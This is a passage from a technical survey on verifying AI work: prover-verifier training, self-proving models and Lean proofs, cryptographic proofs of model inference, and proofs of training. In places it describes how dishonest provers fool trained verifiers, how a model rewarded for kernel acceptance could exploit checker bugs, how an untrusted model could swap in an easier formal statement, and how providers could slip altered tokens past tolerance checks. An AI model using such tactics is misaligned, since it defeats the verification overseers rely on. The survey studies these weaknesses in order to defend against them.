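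They then replaced some of the verifier's verdicts in the training data with the correct ones. This made the verifier trained alone much more accurate but had little effect on average accuracy in the games, so the original 11% gain was probably due partly to a weak baseline. The change also reduced persistent errors in every game, especially in debate.

### Trained soundness and proved soundness

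Freivalds' check misses a wrong matrix product with probability at most 1/p, no matter how the prover chose it. Nobody has such a bound for a trained verifier. If a trained verifier rejects 3,000 independent false solutions from a particular prover, we can be 95% confident that this prover fools it less than once in a thousand attempts on similar problems. But another prover, or the same one after more training, may find an argument that fools the verifier every time.

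Kirchner and colleagues require soundness only against provers from the same model family, because a developer needs to trust only the models it uses. This is sensible, but the requirement still covers every model that training could produce from that family, and they acknowledge that no simple test covers them all. The equilibrium theorems don't help much either, because they establish that an equilibrium is sound but don't guarantee that training a large network has reached one. Hammond and Adam-Day state that their methods do not currently guarantee safety.

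Stronger attacks would most directly narrow the difference. Testers could freeze a verifier and attack it with provers that are more capable than those in training, come from other model families or have access to its weights. They should also report how much computation each successful attack needed. If that amount rises steeply from round to round, a developer has some reason to trust the verifier against attackers whose computing resources are known. OpenAI's results suggest such a rise, but 8,000 training steps is few for a determined attacker. For human verifiers, the most useful evidence would be a properly randomized trial with sneaky solutions.

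The choice of test problems also matters. In the code experiment, GPT-4o-mini produced the bugs and the prover only defended them. A dishonest model that wrote the program itself could choose a bug it knew the verifier would miss. Hammond and Adam-Day propose adding a player that searches for the inputs on which the verifier does worst.

They also prove that training for good average performance can sometimes bound the worst case. Their conditions are demanding:

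- **Similar inputs must have similar error rates.** This is implausible for code, where changing seven characters can make a correct program wrong.
- **The training data must cover every region of possible inputs.** If there are 1,000 regions and the rarest has a probability of one in a million, their formula requires about 11.5 million examples for 99% confidence.
- **Inputs on which the verifier does nearly its worst must be common.** If they make up only 1% of the total, the resulting bound is almost worthless.

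A developer can avoid these difficulties by training only the prover and keeping a fixed verifier that has been proved sound. That requires a formal statement for the verifier to check, and many important tasks have none. Hammond and Adam-Day designed their approach for such tasks. Their motivating example is a program whose requirements are partly stated in ordinary language and partly left to people's background knowledge. A program can be proved to meet a formal specification and still not do what the customer wanted. A trained verifier can at least learn from examples of what customers accept, so if it is well tested, it may be more useful here than a proof based on the wrong specification.

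So far this is more a motivation for the research than a finding. In each of these experiments, a program could determine the right answers, and the training depended on them. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where correct answers are impractical to collect, unless legibility learned on one kind of problem carries over to others, which they did not test. Researchers could test this by training a prover and verifier on mathematics and code, then having experts check the arguments the verifier accepts in a field such as law, where it never saw the right answers.

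## Models that supply a formal proof with each answer

If a task has a precisely defined right answer, developers can keep the verifier fixed and train only the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call the trained prover a self-proving model. It answers a question as any language model would. The verifier, an ordinary program, then sends the model queries about its answer for a fixed number of rounds and accepts or rejects the answer.

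### A guarantee for every question and one for the average

The verifier is statistically sound, meaning that for every question, it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, even if the prover has read the verifier's code.

The guarantee about the model is weaker because it holds only on average. The model's verifiability, β, is the probability that it convinces the verifier on a question drawn at random from a given distribution, such as the questions users typically ask. A model with 96% verifiability may still fail every time on some rare kind of question, and its success rate may drop if users start asking different questions. Amit and colleagues settle for an average because nobody can expect training to produce a perfect prover.

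Together, the two guarantees limit how often the model is wrong. The verifier accepts wrong answers on at most a share s of all questions, so the model answers at least a share β − s correctly. With β = 0.96 and s = 0.01, that is at least 95%.

A user usually cares about one particular answer. If that answer is wrong, the verifier accepts it with probability at most s, but this doesn't mean that an accepted answer is wrong with probability at most s. Suppose s is 1% and a model gets one question in a thousand right. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier may accept the right one and about ten wrong ones. Running the verification five times with fresh random choices reduces s to one in ten billion, so the verifier would almost never accept a wrong answer. A rejection is less informative, because the model may have found the right answer but failed to prove it.

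### A certificate for the greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. Suppose a model receives 84 and 30, answers 6, and sends the numbers −1 and 3 as its proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

The divisions show that 6 is a common divisor. The equation shows that there is no larger one, because any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides −1 × 84 + 3 × 30, which is 6. The multipliers −1 and 3 are called Bézout coefficients, and every pair of positive whole numbers has such coefficients.

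A wrong answer always fails one of the checks. If the model outputs 3, then 3 divides both numbers, but every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6, so no coefficients give 3. If it outputs 12, the coefficients −2 and 6 satisfy the equation, but 12 doesn't divide 30. The soundness error is therefore zero, and the verifier doesn't need to ask questions or toss coins.

Euclid's algorithm finds both the answer and the coefficients by repeated division:

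- 84 = 2 × 30 + 24
- 30 = 1 × 24 + 6
- 24 = 4 × 6

The last nonzero remainder is 6. Working backwards gives 6 = 30 − 24 = 30 − (84 − 2 × 30) = 3 × 30 − 84.

### Learning to prove

In transcript learning, developers collect conversations in which the verifier accepted a right answer and train the model to reproduce the prover's part. This increases the probability that the model matches the examples. That probability can't exceed the model's verifiability, and it may be lower because the model can also convince the verifier in other ways. For example, the coefficients 4 and −11 also work for 84 and 30.

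The developers need a source of accepted conversations. If the honest prover is efficient, they can run it to generate them. Otherwise, they can sometimes start from the solution and construct the question. For example, a certificate that a large number p is prime may require the prime factors of p − 1, which are generally hard to find. It is much easier to choose the factors first, multiply them and test whether the product plus 1 is prime. Choosing 2, 3 and 7 gives 42, and 43 is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns in how the developers constructed them instead of a general skill.

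Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback needs no examples. The model attempts an answer and a proof, and the training program updates the model's weights only if the verifier accepts. A model that never succeeds would learn nothing, so Amit and colleagues begin with transcript learning.

They trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

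| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not trained to prove |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained on plain transcripts failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, although only 1.2% of them were wrong. About 97% of the answers the verifier rejected were therefore right. Verifier feedback helped, but it took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. The paper's text describes a rise from 40% to 79.3%, which differs slightly from the figure in the table.

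The best version of the model first writes out some steps of Euclid's algorithm, and a simple program removes them before the proof goes to the verifier. The model proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than its training examples showed, so it did not merely copy those steps.

Standard algorithms already find GCDs, so the experiment mainly shows that a model can be very accurate and still much worse at proving its answers. Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning succeeds with enough examples, but their proof assumes a mathematical condition (concavity) that neural networks don't generally meet. Their bound on the number of examples grows with the square of the proof's length, which is a reason to prefer short proofs.

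Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which many developers now use to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. But this training doesn't necessarily give users the same protection, because the reward often comes from comparing the model's answer with an answer key, and a user with a new question has no key.

### Lean as a general verifier

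The GCD verifier works for only one task, and Amit and colleagues train a separate model for each task. A proof assistant provides one verifier for every statement that can be written in its language. Amit and colleagues count models that write proofs for proof assistants as self-proving models.

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a proof is a piece of data that a program can check. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Cameron Freer, gives the example "3 is odd". Lean can define a number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. A proof then consists of the value k = 1 and a proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. Longer proofs combine such objects according to fixed rules, and a program called the kernel checks that each combination follows them.

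Lean's standard kernel has about 8,000 lines of code. The program that finds the proof can be far larger and completely unreliable, because the kernel rejects its mistakes. The AI model is the prover and the kernel is the verifier. The proof is a single message, and there is no soundness error as long as Lean's logic is consistent and the kernel has no bugs.

Most work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a shared library that contained 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions in March 2026. AI developers already use Lean to check their models' work. The company Harmonic used it to check all the solutions its model Aristotle submitted for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025).

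### The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

The largest example so far concerns a problem that Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. The Riemann zeta function, ζ(s), extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which has far-reaching consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The generalized hypothesis is the corresponding claim for Dirichlet L-functions, which come from related sums such as 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + ….

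On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved both hypotheses with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no proof for people to read. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his informal account of them "might make zero sense".

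A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its library, certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In a joint statement quoted at length in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) specifies that the certification covers the classical hypothesis.

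The main evidence for the generalized version is a log of checks by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarizes the log, and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) adds that the result covers all Dirichlet L-functions but not the wider classes of functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures. The table below combines the checks from the log and the joint statement.

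| Check | Result | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the code | All 175,187 files compiled without errors | Missing or broken parts |
| Run separately written proof checkers | Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three; lean4lean accepted all 175,187 files | Invalid steps and bugs in any one checker |
| Compare the theorems with the intended statements | All five main theorems matched | A proof of something else |
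| List the axioms | Only Lean's three standard axioms | Assuming the result |

TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people also compiled the library independently and obtained the same proof file. The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. Sutherland's own run of Lean's standard kernel on the full export was still in progress on 22 November, although the joint statement already listed that kernel among the checkers.

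*Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* had predicted that a review would probably take weeks, but Con-leche's check took three minutes, not counting the time to compile and export the code. According to HeadTopics, Alpöge's research took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. The difference shows how much easier it can be to check a proof than to find one.

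The certificate doesn't help people understand the proof. IBTimes Australia reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, was excited by the result but noted that nobody yet fully understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. These are good reasons to keep studying the argument, but they don't cast doubt on the theorem. A reader who wants to know only whether the hypothesis is true can rely on the checkers.

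### What people still have to read and trust

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Suppose someone defines the GCD of 84 and 30 as a number that divides both and forgets to require that it be the largest. Lean would then accept a valid proof that 1 is a GCD.

Reading the statement is much less work than reading the proof. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to put into words:

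For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition s ≠ 1 is necessary because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. A reader also has to check Mathlib's definition of ζ and the definitions it depends on. Loeffler and Stoll described this formalization, including the formal statement, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before Alpöge's announcement. So neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen a convenient definition, and the reviewers didn't have to start from nothing. Sutherland also tested whether he could use the proof to derive an equivalent form of the hypothesis, a useful way to look for mistakes in definitions.

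The axioms need checking because Lean lets authors add their own. An author could simply declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Authors can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A file of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics uses it for the Riemann hypothesis. A single Lean command lists everything a theorem assumes, so these shortcuts are easy to spot. The three standard axioms say, roughly, that:

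- logically equivalent statements are equal;
- mathematicians may treat equivalent objects as one, as when they treat 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction;
- they may pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, without saying which.

Mathematicians use all three routinely, so accepting them requires no more trust than accepting most published proofs.

People also have to trust the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in one written in a different language. The joint statement adds that two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. These formal proofs depend on assumptions and don't protect against faulty hardware.

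Kernel bugs are more serious when the prover is an AI. Human mathematicians rarely have a reason to look for them, but a model rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof earns as much for exploiting a bug as for writing a valid proof. Subramanian describes a tool called comparator that guards against this. People put the intended theorem in a trusted file, and comparator builds the model's submission in isolation and uses an external checker to compare it against that theorem.

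### Which tasks have a formal statement

Formal proof suits mathematics best, and some software comes close. Amazon Web Services uses a system called Cedar to decide who may access what. Subramanian illustrates this kind of system with the rule that if any policy denies access, the final decision must be a denial. This rule is precise enough to prove. The work on Cedar's Lean model uncovered four bugs that testing had missed.

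Cryptographic code is another good candidate, because its designers usually define mathematically what it should compute. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translate code from the programming language Rust into Lean, then use Aristotle and another AI prover to prove that it meets its mathematical specification. They point out that the AI provers can't compromise soundness because the kernel checks every proof. However, the proofs show only that the translated code meets the specification, so people still have to trust the translation tools and the specification itself.

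A formal proof may also cover less of a product than customers assume. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces proofs that programs ran correctly. After a bug was discovered in SP1 Hypercube, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explained that the project had established strong security properties for only certain parts of the system.

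For other tasks, a proof may cover only part of what matters. An engineer can prove that a bridge design satisfies certain equations, but not that the equations account for everything that will happen to the bridge. A model can prove that a delivery route visits every address and is 80 kilometres long on a given map, but proving that no shorter route exists may be impractical. For most requests, such as drafting a fair contract or giving sensible medical advice, nobody has a formal definition of success. Harmonic's chief executive limited his company's promise of no hallucinations to "quantitative reasoning domains".

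A model could translate an ordinary question into Lean before trying to prove the answer. Gozon and Tian treat this step, called autoformalization, as a separate open problem. If the same untrusted model writes both the statement and the proof, it can substitute a statement that is easier to prove than the one the user meant. The kernel would accept the proof, and a user who can't read Lean couldn't notice the substitution.

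## Proving that an output came from a given model

A model is a fixed, if very long, calculation, so whether it produced a given answer is a precise question even when nobody can formally define a good answer. A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model gets back only text, and might never notice if the provider used a cheaper model, rounded the weights more coarsely or returned a stored reply. *VeriLLM* (2025) mentions less obvious changes, such as altering the customer's prompt for commercial reasons. Safety testers have a similar problem, because a company could submit one model for testing and serve another.

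### The exact claim

The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, θ. For an input x and an output y, the proof certifies that

y = f(θ, x),

where f is the calculation the model performs. The definition of f has to settle every detail, including how to round each number and how to choose each token (a word or part of a word). If the model chooses tokens at random, the input includes the seed that determines the random numbers. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a proof system that derives this seed from a number the customer supplies, so the provider can't try seeds until it gets a reply it likes.

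Models normally compute with floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation, and the results can vary slightly between machines. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result. Researchers therefore convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of small units, and prove that the output came from this converted model.

### Turning one layer into a proof

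A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Within a layer, the attention stage brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. The layers apply a few other functions between matrix multiplications, including softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

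The prover first commits to the model's weights in a form that suits sum-check. For any table of 2ⁿ numbers, exactly one polynomial in n variables has degree at most 1 in each variable and gives the table's entries when the variables are 0 or 1. The prover commits to this polynomial for the table of weights and can later prove its value at any point the verifier picks. The same commitment works for all later proofs about the model, although some systems limit the number of proofs.

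The next step is to convert the decimals to whole numbers. In units of 1/256, 0.73 becomes 187 and 1.17 becomes 300. Their product is 56,100 in units of 1/65,536, so the model divides by 256 and, in the simplest scheme, rounds down to 219. The prover supplies the quotient 219 and the remainder 36, and the proof shows that 256 × 219 + 36 = 56,100 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 255. Without the second condition, the prover could claim a quotient of 218 with a remainder of 292.

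Proof systems calculate modulo a prime, so large results wrap around, which creates another opportunity to cheat. Modulo 101, for instance, 60 + 60 equals 19. Sable uses a prime just below 2³¹ because computers handle numbers of that size quickly, but adding up 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can already give a result near 2²⁹. Solberg proves bounds for each operation to ensure that no result wraps around.

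For matrix products, Freivalds' check would require the verifier to hold both matrices, including the weights. Sum-check avoids this. Suppose A contains the numbers for 4,096 tokens, B contains weights, both have 4,096 rows and columns, and the prover claims that C = AB. Let a, b and c be the polynomials that extend the three tables. The verifier picks a random point r for the rows of C and a random point s for its columns. If the product is right, then

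c(r, s) = Σ a(r, k) · b(k, s),

where k runs through all 4,096 combinations of 12 zeros and ones. After 12 rounds of sum-check, the verifier needs only one value of a and one of b. The prover opens the weight commitment to prove the value of b. The value of a concerns the input to this multiplication, so the proof of the preceding step has to establish it. The prover's extra work is roughly proportional to the number of entries in the matrices, far less than the multiplication itself, so matrix products are comparatively cheap to prove.

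The activation function in the MLP, the normalization that rescales each list, and softmax are harder to prove because they involve exponentials and square roots, which aren't low-degree polynomials. The usual solution is a public table that lists the function's value for every permitted input. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 rows each. For softmax, one table supplies the exponentials, and the proof checks the division by multiplying the result by the divisor.

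The prover also has to show that every value it used really is in the table. Sable does this with Ulrich Haböck's LogUp method, which first combines each input and its output into a single number. If the prover looked up the numbers a₁, a₂, … in a table with entries t₁, t₂, …, the verifier picks a random α and the proof shows that

Σ 1/(α − aᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ),

where mⱼ is the number of times the prover claims to have used entry j. Suppose the table contains 3, 4 and 5, and the prover looked up 3, 3 and 5. Both sides then equal 2/(α − 3) + 1/(α − 5). If the prover had used a 7, the left side would contain 1/(α − 7), which nothing on the right could match, and the sides would differ for nearly every α.

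These sums are also modulo p, so if a prover used the same false value exactly p times, its contribution to the sum would be zero. This is a concern for long inputs because Sable's proof for 16,384 tokens involves about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Solberg therefore splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts.

The last task is to connect the layers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts these methods to prove test scores, starts from a claim about the final output. The proof for each layer reduces a claim about its output to one about its input, until the only claim left is about the text given to the model, which the verifier can check. Wang instead proves each layer separately, so many computers can work at once. The prover commits to the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and the proofs for both layers must use that commitment.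 Wang also suggests which layers to check first when time is short, but a verifier who skips a layer won't detect tampering there.

### From image classifiers to language models

In 2017, Zahra Ghodsi, Tianyu Gu and Siddharth Garg applied sum-check to small neural networks in a system called SafetyNets. They used squaring as the activation function because a square is already a polynomial. In 2021, zkCNN added an efficient sum-check protocol for convolutions, the main operation in many image classifiers. zkLLM (2024) combined sum-check with lookups and a special protocol for attention, which made it possible to prove the outputs of language models with up to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). zkGPT (2025), by Qu, Sun and colleagues, reduced the proving time for GPT-2, a much smaller model, to about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

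*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, which researchers at Anthropic and several other institutions released in November 2026, the same month Sable appeared. The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token.

| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | What the figures cover |
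|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 s | 188 kB | 4 s | One pass through the model |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | – | 22 s | 101 kB | – | One pass through the model |
| ZKTorch (2025) | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | – | 599 s | – | 12 s | One pass through the model |
| NanoZK (2026) | One layer of width 128 | – | 94 s | 5.7 kB | 1.8 s | One small layer |
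| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 512 | 131 s | – | Under 0.5 s | Only the main operations |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | The whole reply, including the choice of every token |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 | About 9 s | 18.8 MB | 17 s | One pass and the choice of one token |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the hardware ranges from ordinary processors to an H100, a data-centre GPU (graphics processor). FlashProve's nine seconds is also an average per request, from a batch of 24 that takes nearly four minutes to prove. *ZKTorch* (2025) provides a better comparison because it compares two systems on identical hardware. The earlier system, ZKML, took 3,601 seconds for GPT-2.

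NanoZK's results need the most caution. GPT-2's layers have a width of 768, but Wang ran out of memory when trying to prove a complete layer of width 256. The 68-second figure for a GPT-2 layer is a projection for a GPU. Wang compares it with zkGPT's 21.8 seconds, but that time covers all 12 layers. At the projected speed, NanoZK would take about 14 minutes to prove all 12 one after another.

Proving time doesn't always grow in proportion to input length. In tests of another proof system, DeepProve, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that going from 4 to 32 tokens made proofs for two GPT-2 models only about 1.8 times slower. Attention takes up a larger share of the work on long inputs because its work grows with the square of the length. At 16,384 tokens, it accounts for about half of Sable's work.

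### The cost compared with plain inference

Plain inference, which means running a model without a proof, takes about 5 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations for zkLLM's largest model to process 2,048 tokens, at two operations per parameter per token. The GPU that zkLLM used can do this in well under a second, so the 803-second proof probably took more than a thousand times as long.

*DiFR* (2025) repeats a more pessimistic estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, plus 23 days for commitments. The estimate multiplies the time for a single pass by 2,000. Although a model has to write its tokens one at a time, a prover that already has the complete text can check the prediction at every position in one pass. The commitment to the weights also has to be made only once.

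The overhead is now much smaller. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model, which costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens at public GPU prices. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving software, and 94 times at the heaviest load. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

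A 50-fold overhead is still too high for a provider to prove every reply. It could instead commit to all its replies and prove a random 1% of them, chosen after it has committed. At the rates above, this would add roughly 40 to 95% to its GPU costs.

The integer model may also be worse than the original. Sable's most likely next token is the same as the ordinary model's at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. Solberg attributes about a third of this loss to storing some of the numbers in the attention stage in eight bits. On tests of knowledge and school mathematics, the integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Wang measured almost no loss from lookup tables with 16-bit precision, which suggests that the tables themselves needn't make a model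 much worse.

FlashProve's integer model and ordinary floating-point inference prefer different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if the differences are independent, a 100-token reply would match at every position less than once in a thousand attempts. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from floating-point inference matched the integer model at every position. A provider that wants to prove its replies exactly therefore has to serve the integer model from the start.

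### Re-running a sample of replies

A verifier who has the weights can run the model again, but an honest second run may give a different result. Floating-point numbers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting first and adding 1 afterwards gives 1.

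A GPU adds up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is processing. Because of rounding, the total can vary with the order, usually by a tiny amount. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. Providers can reduce this variation by fixing the order of operations, though this usually makes the model slower.

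The verifier can feed the recorded reply back into the model instead of generating a new one. An early difference between the two runs then no longer changes everything that follows, so the verifier can compare them position by position. In TOPLOC, a method from 2025, the provider stores a fingerprint of the model's largest internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier recomputes these values and accepts small deviations. The TOPLOC paper reports that the method detected every changed model, prompt and numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms.

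In the simpler of the two methods in *DiFR*, the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so an honest reply should contain almost exactly the tokens that the verifier's model would choose. Within 300 tokens, this method ranked a random sample from a model with weights rounded to four bits as more suspicious than a random sample from the genuine model over 99.9% of the time. The second method compares fingerprints made from compressed internal values and needed only two tokens for the same result.

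To set a tolerance, the verifier runs the genuine model on various machines and measures how much the results differ. The tolerance should be high enough that honest providers rarely exceed it and low enough to catch the substitutions that matter. Suppose honest runs disagree at 1% of positions, while a substitute disagrees at 13.7%, as Sable's integer model does with its original. The verifier checks 100 tokens and flags the provider if six or more mismatch. If mismatches are independent, it would flag an honest provider about once in 1,900 such checks and catch the substitute 99.6% of the time. Real mismatches tend to cluster, so the verifier would have to confirm these rates by experiment.

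However, a dishonest provider can exploit the tolerance. Five altered tokens out of 100 would pass this check, and a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a reply. The verifier can also flag any token that is very unlikely under the genuine model, but the provider could still choose between tokens with nearly equal scores. Detection rates for known substitutes don't show how well a method would work against a provider that designs changes to stay within the limits.

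Checking only a sample limits the guarantee further. If a provider uses the wrong model for 1% of its replies, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it alters one important reply in a million, 300 checks will almost certainly miss it. Re-running a sample therefore works well against a provider that routinely uses a cheaper model to save money, but much less well against rare, targeted changes.

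A verifier also needs a copy of the model and the hardware to run it, so customers of a company that keeps its weights secret can't use these methods. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the verifier holds only a commitment to the weights. The provider commits to all the internal values of a run, then reveals those along a randomly chosen path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and verifying takes 12.4 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The method assumes that different models produce clearly different internal values. That is plausible if the provider substitutes an entirely different model, but a provider that tampers with only a few values may escape detection because the path is unlikely to pass through them.

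### What a verified reply establishes

If the proof system is sound and the proof covers every token, the provider cannot have used other weights, rounded them more coarsely than declared or changed a word afterwards. But Solberg notes that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but its rule is looser than requiring the top choice, which leaves the provider some freedom. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cuts short still passes. The statement that Sable proves includes both sampling and the rule for when to stop.

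Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve keeps the weights secret but not the model's architecture. The provider must prepare a new commitment, which takes about 39 minutes, after roughly 16 million requests. Infobae adds that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights, a risk that FlashProve doesn't yet address.

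Anyone checking a proof also has to trust the software. The FlashProve team proved the protocol's security in Lean and wrote a slow reference verifier in the same language. The fast verifier, written in C++, agreed with the reference on every test proof but has no formal guarantee. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

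The commitment identifies a set of weights but doesn't show where they came from or how the model behaves. If a model has a hidden harmful behaviour, all its replies can still have valid proofs. The proof is more useful for safety if testers have examined the model under the same commitment, because customers then know the test results apply to the model they are using. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help check whether companies comply with requirements to slow AI development.

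The input x can also be misleading. Providers often add their own instructions to a customer's prompt, and NanoZK allows the prover to keep the input hidden behind a commitment. A provider could then try ten sets of hidden instructions and deliver the reply it prefers, with a valid proof. Even if the customer can see all of x, the input may contain a forged document or a false search result.

The proof covers only the computation that produced the output y. If the model is an agent whose output is a command, a proof can show that the model produced the command, but not that another program carried it out unchanged. The proof also does not rule out that the provider ran other models on the same request and acted on their outputs instead.

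## Proving how a model was trained

If a developer says it trained a model only on licensed text, or removed instructions for making weapons from the training data, outsiders usually have to take its word. A proof of training would help them check such claims because it would cover the whole calculation that produced the weights, whereas a commitment covers only the finished weights.

### The statement

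The developer publishes commitments to a dataset D and to the finished weights θ. It also declares a training algorithm, the starting weights θ₀ and a seed s that determines the random numbers. The proof certifies that

θ = Train(D, θ₀, s).

If the developer can choose the seed freely, it can train many times and prove only the run whose result it likes. This takes a lot of computation for a large model but little for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The seed also fixes the order of the examples, because otherwise the developer could commit to a large, harmless dataset and then train repeatedly on a few of its documents.

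The starting weights matter because they may already contain a hidden behaviour. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) starts from a public set of weights. Its commitment to the dataset also covers the data's sources, processing and licences. A proof can then show that the developer used data labelled with a certain licence, but not that the label is correct.

### One training step

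Training repeats one short calculation many times. In the forward pass, the model processes a small batch of examples, and the program calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. In the backward pass, the program calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change with each weight. The update then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

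Consider a model with a single weight w that predicts wx for an input x. Suppose w = 2, x = 3 and the right answer is 9. The prediction is 6, so the error is −3. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is −3 × 3 = −9. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is

2 − 0.1 × (−9) = 2.9,

and the prediction improves to 8.7. The proof has to show that all these calculations are right, that the pair (3, 9) is in the committed dataset, and that the previous step really ended with w = 2.

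In a neural network, the forward pass multiplies a layer's inputs X by its weights W. The backward pass needs two more matrix products. If G is the gradient for the layer's outputs, XᵀG is the gradient for the weights and GWᵀ is the gradient passed to the previous layer (ᵀ swaps rows and columns). The proof therefore covers three large products per layer instead of one. The prover can use the same methods as for a model's output, with sum-check for the products and lookup tables for the other functions, but it also needs tables for the derivatives of those functions.

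Updates also need finer rounding. A change of 0.001 rounds to zero in units of 1/256, so the weight would never move. Language model developers commonly use optimizers such as AdamW, which keep running averages of past gradients for every weight. The proof would have to cover those averages too.

### Linking the steps

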